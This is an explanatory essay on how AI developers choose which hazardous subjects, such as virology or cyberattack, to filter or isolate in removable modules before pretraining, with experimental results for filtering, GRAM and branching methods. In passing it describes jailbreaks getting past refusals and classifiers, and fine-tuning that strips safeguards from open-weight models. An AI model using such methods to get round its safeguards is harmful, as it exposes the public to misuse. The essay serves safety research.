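# Choosing which hazardous knowledge to separate before an AI model is trained, and the cost of choosing wrongly

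## What is decided before training, and why it is hard to change

A hazard taxonomy lists the subjects that an AI developer treats as hazardous and sets the boundaries between them and everything else. The usual entries come from cyberattack and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If a developer uses the taxonomy only to decide which requests a finished model should refuse, the developer can revise it at any time. Using it to decide what the model learns means writing it before training begins, and the training run then builds it into the model.

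Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model works through a very large body of text, predicts each fragment from the ones before it, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as often the stage that needs the most computation and data. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from web pages, reference works, technical documentation and source code in many languages. That is too much for people to read, so software sorts it using rules that people wrote beforehand.

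Some of what a model learns this way is dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the standard examples. Knowledge of cybersecurity can help someone patch a flaw or exploit it, and knowledge of virology can help someone develop a vaccine or a deadlier pathogen. A hazard taxonomy is hard to write because the beneficial and harmful uses often depend on the same facts.

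### Guarding the answers or limiting the knowledge

Most safeguards in use today control a model's output but leave the hazardous knowledge in its weights. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous content. A user who finds a wording that gets past these defences (a jailbreak) therefore obtains the knowledge. The research group EleutherAI says in its post *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge a model has already learned is plausible only where users reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

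Developers can instead control what the model knows. Data filtering removes text on chosen subjects before the model trains on it. A newer approach lets the model learn from that text but confines what it learns to a module, a set of weights reserved for one subject, which the developer can delete or switch off after training. The core consists of the remaining, general-purpose weights and the general data that trains them.

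A jailbreak cannot draw out knowledge that a model lacks, but a user can supply that knowledge by pasting a hazardous protocol into the conversation or having the model look it up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, found that filtered models can use information supplied in this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, therefore recommends in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) combining filtering with other safeguards.

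### What can happen to a virology paper

Suppose the training data contain a paper on how certain mutations change a virus's ability to infect human cells. Before training starts, the developer's software compares the paper with the hazard taxonomy and sends it one of three ways.

If the taxonomy of hazardous knowledge does not cover a paper's subject, training on that paper changes the model's core weights. What the model learns from the paper spreads through the same weights that hold grammar, arithmetic and school biology, so nobody can later identify and remove it.

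If the taxonomy covers a paper's subject and the developer filters the training data, the software removes the paper. No version of the model then learns from it, including a version meant for a vaccine laboratory. A developer who wants one model with advanced virology knowledge and another without it has to train them separately, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

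If the developer uses modules, training on a virology paper updates the virology module and leaves the model's core weights frozen, though the model still uses the core's general knowledge to predict the text. The developer can later delete the module from the public version and keep it in the vaccine laboratory's version. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio tested this with four subjects, using an experimental method called GRAM. Each subject could be switched on or off, so one training run produced 16 capability profiles, each a different set of subjects left on in a version of the model.

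All of this depends on the software recognising the paper as hazardous virology. A paper on a vaccine against the same virus will share much of its vocabulary and many of its facts, and the taxonomy has to class that paper as either hazardous or ordinary. Hazardous and ordinary knowledge are entangled when they overlap so much that no method can remove one without harming the other. Anthropic describes this as an open problem for both filtering and modules.

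### Choices that close and choices that stay open

The training run settles some of these matters for good and leaves others to the developer's later judgement.

| Choice | When the developer makes it | What a later change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Which subjects are on the list, and where each one ends | Before pretraining | A new training run, or a repair to the finished weights |
| Whether text on a listed subject is dropped or trains a module | Before pretraining | The same |
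| Which modules are on in a given version | After training | Switching or deleting a module |
| What the model refuses | After pretraining | Further training of the finished model |
| What classifiers block | At any time | New rules and a retrained classifier |
| Who may use which version | At release or later | New terms of access |

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) compares the three stages at which developers can control a model. It rates controls at the moment of use as easy to modify and pretraining data filtering as moderate to difficult. According to the paper, filtering requires very large amounts of computing power and access to the whole training pipeline.

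Recent releases show how much developers can still change after training. After launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology classifier's rules to let more benign work through, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It took comments from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier on the new rules and checked that it still caught harmful requests. It did not have to change the model's weights. In September, the company released one new model in two forms that differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model but less restricted. OpenAI announced a similar plan for GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra*, under which only a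 group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

Nothing comparable exists for text the core has already been trained on. Testing a list in advance is also hard, because experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls filtering training data "deceptively difficult" for reasons that include its cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality and the many languages of internet text.

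Developers' usual safety procedure also comes too late to guide what is separated before training. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with CBRN weapons, and adds safeguards if it has. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This procedure works for classifiers and access rules, which a company can add after testing the model. But a hazard taxonomy for pretraining is needed before the model exists, so developers have to base it on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, or on tests of earlier and smaller models.

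### Leaving a subject out and putting too much in

Any restriction on AI that hinders misuse tends to hinder legitimate use as well, a difficulty that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) named the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". In a hazard taxonomy, the tradeoff takes the form of two errors. Omission is leaving out a subject that belongs on the list, and over-inclusion is listing a subject, or part of one, that does not.

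Separating too much knowledge and separating too little harm different people and are discovered in different ways. Over-inclusion harms legitimate users, such as a virologist who gets poor answers about ordinary laboratory work, notices at once and can complain. An omission puts the potential victims of misuse at risk, and it can go unnoticed until somebody runs the right test or does the harm.

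The training method also affects how much can be done about each kind of error. If a subject is filtered out unnecessarily, every version of the model lacks it. If the subject is put in a module instead, the developer can switch it back on for trusted users or for everyone, so the error only affects who has access. Modules don't help when the developer fails to separate a hazardous subject. Text on that subject has trained the core, so every capability profile includes what the model learned from it, and only refusals, classifiers and access rules can keep that knowledge from users.

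Software that applies a correct list of hazardous subjects will still misjudge some papers, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the pretraining run is large enough. Leaving a subject off the list is a different kind of error, because the software then lets through every document on that subject.

Even a complete list of hazardous subjects would not guarantee a harmless core. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may combine harmless pieces, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimisation techniques, into help with a dangerous synthesis. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Whoever writes a hazard taxonomy must therefore partly guess which subjects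 to list in order to control a model's abilities.

### What developers say they filter

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026 by the governance research group GovAI, lists filtering pretraining data as one of five current practices against extreme misuse, alongside post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. Filtering is not necessarily the main safeguard among these. A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had reported that developers relied more heavily on measures that take effect after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably.

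The developers' documents contain much less detail than a reader would need to reproduce a list of hazardous knowledge. The most specific statement comes from OpenAI, about the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company wrote that it had reused its CBRN filters to filter the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". This statement identifies a subject but does not define its boundaries.

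OpenAI disclosed less about its much more capable GPT-6 Astra. The training-data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering and gives one purpose for it, to reduce personal information. In its summary for the EU, OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and lists keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers against illegal material. OpenAI identifies the list it consults on copyright, the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for piracy, but names no hazardous subject. Yet Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and the protections it describes for that risk are refusals, monitoring, restricted access and tighter internal security.

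Anthropic is no more forthcoming about its production models. The *Claude Fable 5* system card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but "classification" could mean screening for weapons knowledge or just for web page quality. The company has published on its Anthropic Alignment Science blog an experiment in filtering CBRN information out of pretraining data, but the experiment doesn't establish whether Anthropic filtered Claude's training data this way. Anthropic says explicitly that it has not used GRAM's removable modules in any production model and is not sure that it ever will.

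Vague wording of this kind can cover very different practices. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the section on safety filtering of pretraining data covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content, while detection tailored to "individual harms" is only a plan for future training runs. A developer can therefore truthfully report safety filtering without having the kind of hazard taxonomy discussed here. Because OpenAI is silent about Astra, we can't tell whether it used a detailed CBRN filter or none.

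*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out what developers might tell outside evaluators. Even its minimal level of disclosure includes which topics and sources were excluded from the training data and which dual-use topics were kept. Developers may tell evaluators in confidence what they leave out of public documents. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the general secrecy about pretraining comes from competition and worry about copyright claims.

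### Why open weights raise the stakes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall it after release, and the safeguards in the lower rows of the table above become much less effective. Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they are not included with the weights. Access rules stop working once the weights have been downloaded. The downloaded model still refuses harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this. They add that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so that people who could not do this themselves need only download the altered copy.

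In July 2026 Anthropic published a statement on open-weight models by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reports had suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was authoritarian governments with superior AI, a danger he thought did not depend on whether anyone published the weights. Publishing them did matter for his secondary fear, misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open models and nobody can withdraw a model once it is released. He argued that a ban on business use would not help, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate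 American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and mentioned modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

Amodei runs a company that competes with open-weight developers, which is a reason to look for the same premise elsewhere. It turns up in the framework by Tse and colleagues, which the research organisation Concordia AI wrote together with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models. They too hold that open release removes most controls at the point of use and moves the burden back to pretraining, and they count data filtering among the most durable defences available. Their reason is that a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. (A user can still try to teach it, so durable here means resistant to further training and not immune to it.)

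The main disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from openness. Tse and colleagues stress that defenders can inspect and adapt open models and run them on their own machines. Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders in every field. He gives the example of biology, where an attacker might quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to build and distribute. He wants the question settled by testing before release.

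Such testing comes after pretraining, however, so a developer's options after a bad result depend on the list it drew up earlier. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners examined it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Suppose that tests of this kind find dangerous skill in virology. If virology was on the list and has its own module, the developer can delete that module and publish the rest. Otherwise, the developer has to withhold the weights, attempt a repair or train the model again.

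## How training methods turn a list of subjects into a model

Before training starts, someone has to turn each subject on the list, such as "virology", into labelled examples, keywords or a written definition that software can use to decide which text belongs under it. The training method then determines what happens to that text. Filtering discards it, modular pretraining trains reserved weights on it, and branching holds it back until the core is finished.

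### Filtering whole documents

For its *Deep Ignorance* study, EleutherAI built a filter for hazardous biology and published nearly every detail. It borrowed its hazard taxonomy from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test's biology questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and "expanding access". WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these topics and 66,360 on general biology, and the difference between the two collections determined the filter's boundary between hazardous and general biology.

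The filter's first stage looks for keywords. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, picked technical terms out of about 15,000 of the papers on the listed topics and then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.

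The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each document, and the software discards those above a threshold. Nearly all the WMDP papers were scientific articles, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam. The researchers therefore had another model rewrite the papers in those forms and added the results to the classifier's training examples. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took only 0.83% as much compute as training the main model.

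The keywords cover far more than the six topics. A random sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the keywords caught 98% of the documents on the listed topics, but more than half of the documents they flagged were about something else. The classifier is meant to let those unrelated documents back in.

EleutherAI then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered the text. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final phase with more scientific and instructional material. For one model, the researchers filtered by keywords alone in both phases, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. For another, they used keywords alone in the main phase but added the classifier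 in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase to about 5%.

| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on WMDP. The first column leaves out the nearly one-third of the original questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden and somewhat better when they were shown, so they had either picked up some of the knowledge or become good at eliminating wrong answers.

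General knowledge hardly declined, even though the keyword filter removed so much harmless text. In its blog post, EleutherAI took this as a sign that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. But the tests were not designed to detect harm to specialists. The researchers' separate check on harmless biology used high-school and college questions, and it left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much the filter weakened the model in the fields closest to the boundary, where over-inclusion would do the most damage.

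The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on relevant text. After 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the papers that defined the listed topics, they still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard the researchers had added to a finished model, failed quickly, even when they fine-tuned on unrelated encyclopaedia articles. EleutherAI does not consider 10,000 steps a large amount, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. The researchers expect finding good training text to be harder. Making the WMDP test and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000.

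All these results depend on a list that EleutherAI took as given. The filter's keywords came from a set of papers that includes those WMDP's makers used to write the test questions. The experiment shows that software can apply a list with little compute and that the result lasts. It cannot show that the six topics cover the dangerous parts of biology, and the paper says that it does not address where the boundary should run.

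EleutherAI's work on filtering training data hints at what kind of entry suits a filter. Other researchers had filtered out toxic language, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI tentatively suggests that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a model can pick up a tone or a willingness to comply from almost anywhere. If that is right, an entry should name a body of facts, such as methods for modifying a class of viruses, rather than a kind of conduct.

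### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that in documents its classifier marked as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. Many other documents contained a few medical tokens and would have passed a document-level filter. The paper instead marks individual tokens and keeps the text around them. With masking, the marked tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal doesn't train the model on them either, and it replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model never processes the original.

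The experiment used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and treated biology as the related subject to protect. This required a written definition of medicine, which included diagnoses and treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics. It excluded epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy, health policy and genetics with no medical bearing. Someone else might well have included epidemiology. The researchers settled most such cases by checking what came up in the medical exams they planned to use as tests, so here too the list matches the exam by design.

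Nobody could label billions of tokens by hand, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them tied to a recognisable topic. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. The label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". The researchers used these labels to train a small classifier, which sorted the whole body of text.

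The labelling models were far more capable than the models trained in the experiment, the largest of which had 1.8 billion parameters. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes this as an open problem.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not affect their scores in other subjects. The paper also found that an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token removal, and about one thirtieth to match one trained with document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models got larger.

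In the experiments, filtering that began only after 40% of training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer who finishes the list during training has therefore lost most of the benefit.

Label errors also matter, since randomly flipping even a small share of the labels weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold and training a larger model on the text that remains. The lower threshold discards more text of every kind, so it reduces the risk of omission but increases over-inclusion.

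The filtered models could still tell medical from non-medical text, and removing medical tokens even made them easier to train to refuse medical questions. But they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer that filters out two neighbouring subjects may therefore be unable to teach the model to treat questions about them differently, which matters when deciding how finely to divide a list.

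### Giving each subject its own module

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the method behind the removable modules. GRAM builds on earlier work, including the SGTM method. Another group developed NULLs, a method similar to GRAM, at about the same time.

Language models of the usual design, transformers, consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, one part relates the tokens of a text to one another, and another part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's representation separately. GRAM keeps a large MLP as part of the core and places a small additional MLP beside it for every subject on the list. If x is what enters this part of the layer and y is what leaves it, then

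y = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)

E₁ is the core's MLP, which is always on. E₂ to Eₙ are the small MLPs for the individual subjects, and each m is a switch with the value 1 or 0. A subject's module is the set of its small MLPs across all layers. To delete virology, the developer sets its switch to 0 in every layer or removes the virology module's weights from the file.

GRAM controls which parts of the model each batch of training text can update, because the switches would achieve little if every part learned from every text.

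When the batch comes from the general data, the core processes it, and with some probability one randomly chosen module is also switched on. The training step then updates every part that was on. Including a module only some of the time trains the core to work with modules on or off. If a module is never included, the core does worse whenever one is on, and if one is always included, the core does badly without modules because it has come to depend on them.

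When the batch comes from a listed subject, such as virology, the core and that subject's module process it together. The training step always updates the module, but it updates the core only with a probability that the developer chooses. At 0, the core never learns directly from virology papers. Roland and colleagues set the probability to 0.5 in their main experiment, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. They compromised because virology papers also contain ordinary knowledge, from statistics to sentence structure, that improves the core.

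GRAM has stricter requirements for the subject list than filtering does. Its modules are part of the model from the first training step, so the developer must decide how many subjects there are before training begins. Every batch also needs a subject label, whereas filtering only requires a decision about whether to keep the text.

### Measuring what remains

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They start from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given kind of text, and ask how long an ordinary model, trained on everything, took to get that good. For each subject,

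compute ratio = S(loss of the tested model) ÷ S(final loss of the baseline)

where S(ℓ) is the number of training steps after which the baseline reached loss ℓ. To calculate S, the researchers record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve L(s) = A(s + c)^(−α), where s is the number of steps and A, c and α are constants for that subject. Turning the curve round gives S(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − c.

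Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and the model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000. The model's compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for the core and every subject left on, and 0 for every subject removed.

The ratio is useful when compared with that of a filtered model. A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the hazardous knowledge remains, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is plain English and general science, which the core is supposed to have. Even a model that never trained on virology therefore scores well above 0.

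These ratios also can't be used to rank GRAM against token filtering, whose 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a ratio of about 0.00014, because the two papers calculate the figure differently. The amount of text removed differed too. In the token filtering experiment, the document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, whereas each subject in GRAM's main experiment made up only 0.25% of the tokens. An ordinary model learns less from so little text, so removing it leaves a smaller gap.

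### What GRAM achieved

The first tests used about two million children's stories generated by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model. With all the modules deleted, the model continued a story about a strange whirring sound at dawn by describing tiny robots in the fields, but with the module for alien encounters on, it described an alien in the yard.

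| Method | Core | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt, a form of unlearning, changes a finished model's weights to make its predictions on the chosen topics as uncertain as possible. A short round of fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning.

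In the tests on stories, letting the core learn from listed subjects also weakened the separation. As the researchers raised the probability of updating the core from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 for the core and from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics kept, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics. Even with a perfect list, then, a developer has to choose how much separation to give up for a better model.

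GRAM has been tested with longer lists only on these same stories. Roland and colleagues raised the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, while keeping the listed topics' combined share of the training text at 20%. The core stayed at about 0.88 and the retained topics at around 0.9. Removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, and from 0.71 to 0.84 after fine-tuning. Separation became slightly worse as the list grew, which they attribute to each topic having less text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants twenty entries instead of four, but every story had a single label from a tidy set, while real papers can belong to several subjects at once.

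For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. The virology text came from Europe PMC, a biomedical archive. The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers on security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems. The nuclear physics text also came from research papers, many from a US Department of Energy repository. The fourth subject was code in Lisp, a rare programming language, which stood in for a company's private code.

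With its modules switched on or off as required, GRAM roughly matched five separately trained filtered models on the core, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. Training those five models took five times as much compute. Turning on all four modules at once did not make the model worse at virology, even though it had never trained that way. This makes it plausible that one run can yield 16 capability profiles. The developer can also set a module's switch anywhere between 0 and 1 to turn it up gradually. At full strength, virology reached about 0.98.

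Removal withstood fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, while MaxEnt again failed. This was a small attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more text or compute would recover part of the knowledge, as they would from a filtered model.

In this experiment, the researchers labeled text by its source. They counted a paper as cybersecurity if it came from one of three sections of an archive, but those sections also hold a great deal of ordinary work on networks and operating systems. They removed Lisp from the core's code but describe no comparable search for virology in the core's web pages. The result is good evidence that GRAM can keep one collection of documents apart from another. However, the experiment included no test of harmful ability that could show whether the collections match the knowledge a hazard taxonomy is meant to capture.

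Next, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept only virology on. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less. The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language, while large models have time to learn the subject itself and so lose more when it is missing.

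The falling ratio, however, compares each model with an unrestricted model of the same size, and unrestricted models improve as they grow. In their blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. If the concern is a fixed level of dangerous skill, these curves therefore don't show that a larger model with the module deleted is safer than a smaller one.

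The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was also higher than it should have been, because they had changed how they combined updates from different batches without adjusting another setting to match.

GRAM is still far from being a product. The researchers have not tested whether the trend continues in the largest models, and they expect that building GRAM into a production system would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may not want. Further training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests could strengthen or weaken the separation, and they do not know which. They measured only how well the models predict text, which usually tracks performance on practical tasks but may miss something. They also say that entanglement limits GRAM, as it does every other method of this kind.

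### Adding the subjects after the core

Branching has two stages. The developer first filters all the listed subjects out of the data and trains a core model on the rest. It then makes a branch for each subject by training the core further on the text it held back about that subject. The branch can be a complete copy of the model, which takes a lot of computing power to run, or a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to adjust the core's calculations while the core itself stays frozen. To remove the subject, the developer leaves the adapter off.

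In Roland and colleagues' experiments, LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM on most measures, with the same total training compute and the same number of extra weights per subject. When the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, or used small MLPs for the branches, the results depended mainly on the order of training, and the form of the extra weights made little difference.

The order also affects the list. Before pretraining, a developer who plans to branch needs only the outer boundary, meaning everything to keep out of the core. It can decide afterwards how to divide what it kept out. Suppose it has held back all advanced virology. Once the core exists, it could train one adapter for the whole field, or one for vaccine design and another for work on transmissibility, and if the division proves wrong it can train new adapters from the same stored text. With GRAM, that division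 is part of the model from the first training step. (Roland and colleagues used the same four subjects for both methods, so they did not test a late change of this kind. It follows from the order of the steps.)

The developer must set the outer boundary before training the core. Any subject not held back by then becomes part of the core's training, and an adapter can add knowledge to a frozen core but does not remove any. Branching is therefore useful to a developer who is confident about the broad area of danger but unsure how to divide it. Such a developer has reason to draw the outer boundary broadly, because an adapter can restore subjects that were held back unnecessarily.

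But adapters may not restore everything. Each subject in the experiment had only about 40 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues point out that such small amounts favour LoRA, which may lack the capacity to learn from much more. A generous boundary produces these larger amounts of data. The model also generally performed worse with all four adapters on at once than with a single one, whereas GRAM's modules kept their performance when combined. A laboratory that needs three neighbouring subjects might therefore require an adapter trained on all three together, which loses some of the flexibility that a fine division was supposed to provide.

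### When labels are missing

So far, every document had a correct label, at least in the sense that the label matched the document's source. Real training data include a lot of unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues imitated this by removing the labels from half of the training data and training 400-million-parameter models on the result.

Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, so half of the virology papers trained the core. With GRAM, the core and all four modules processed each unlabelled batch, and the training step updated all of them. The researchers also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. They then deleted every module and measured how much knowledge of the four subjects remained.

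| Method, with half the labels missing | Removed subjects | Core |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Data filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | About the same as filtering |

Lower is better in the first column of figures and higher is better in the second. GRAM lost a little general performance but removed the listed subjects far more thoroughly than filtering, the standard against which researchers usually judge removal.

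Roland and colleagues explain their result by an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled virology papers makes the virology module good at predicting virology. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, that module already responds to it most, so most of the learning happens there instead of in the core. Deleting the module therefore also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled papers. Earlier work on related methods found the same pattern, but Roland and colleagues have not yet examined directly whether absorption produced their result.

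If virology is on the list, for example, the developer does not have to find every virology paper, only enough of them for the module to specialise.

Unlike a subject that nobody listed, each of the four subjects in the experiment had a module and kept half of its labels. I estimate from the proportions that this left about 10 million labelled tokens per subject.

Absorption depends on a specialised module, and an omitted subject has none. The developer's software would probably mark text on that subject as general text rather than leave it unlabelled, because its classifier would know only the listed subjects.

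Even if the software left the text unlabelled, some of what the model learns from it might still end up in a neighbouring module. For example, papers on an unlisted toxin could partly train a virology module because they share vocabulary with virology papers. Roland and colleagues did not test this. A test would require withholding the module and all the labels for one subject, deleting the other modules after training, and measuring how much knowledge of the omitted subject remained in the core.

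Which labels are missing also matters. The experiment removed half of the labels regardless of content, so the labelled virology papers were representative of the unlabelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in another language, in an unfamiliar format or on a new technique. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future research.

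## Testing whether a subject can be separated at all

In the experiments described so far, researchers took a list of subjects as given and tested how well a method removed them. Whoever draws up the list must first find out whether removing a subject from the training data would make a model less dangerous, and what the drawbacks would be. A developer can test this by training pairs of small models with the same design and the same amount of text, one on all the data and the other on data without the proposed subject. Computing for a model with 6 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, so a large developer can afford many such pairs.

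The developer compares the filtered model with the unfiltered one on the hazardous skill and on the neighbouring subjects that legitimate users need. It then tries to restore the skill in the filtered model through further training, documents pasted into the prompt or web search, and measures again. If removal makes no difference to the hazardous skill, listing the subject achieves nothing. If performance on the neighbouring subjects falls as much as performance on the hazardous skill, the boundary is in the wrong place, or there may be no good place for it. If web search fully restores the skill, removal protects only against people who use the model without web search.

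### Narrow and broad cuts through Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests SGTM (selective gradient masking), a forerunner of GRAM. It compares SGTM with two filters, which also test how much related material to remove along with a subject. For someone listing subjects to separate, the filters are at least as interesting as the new method.

The models had 254 million parameters, and the full training dataset was 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classification service sorts articles into 64 topics, and each article was assigned only to its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The narrow filter removed the biology articles. The broad filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain some biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps,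 so those with filtered data trained more on the remaining text.

SGTM keeps all the training text and, like GRAM, reserves some weights for the subject. Here, they are one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer. Articles labelled as biology change only these weights. A tenth of the other articles train the model with the reserved weights switched off, and the rest train the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

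To express the damage as compute, they trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve for each kind of text,

ℓ = αC^(−β)

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants. The curve turns each model's loss into a compute ratio like those given for GRAM. (Shilov and colleagues report the shortfall from 1 as a percentage penalty, which the table converts.)

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Culture, geography and history |
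|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Broad filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

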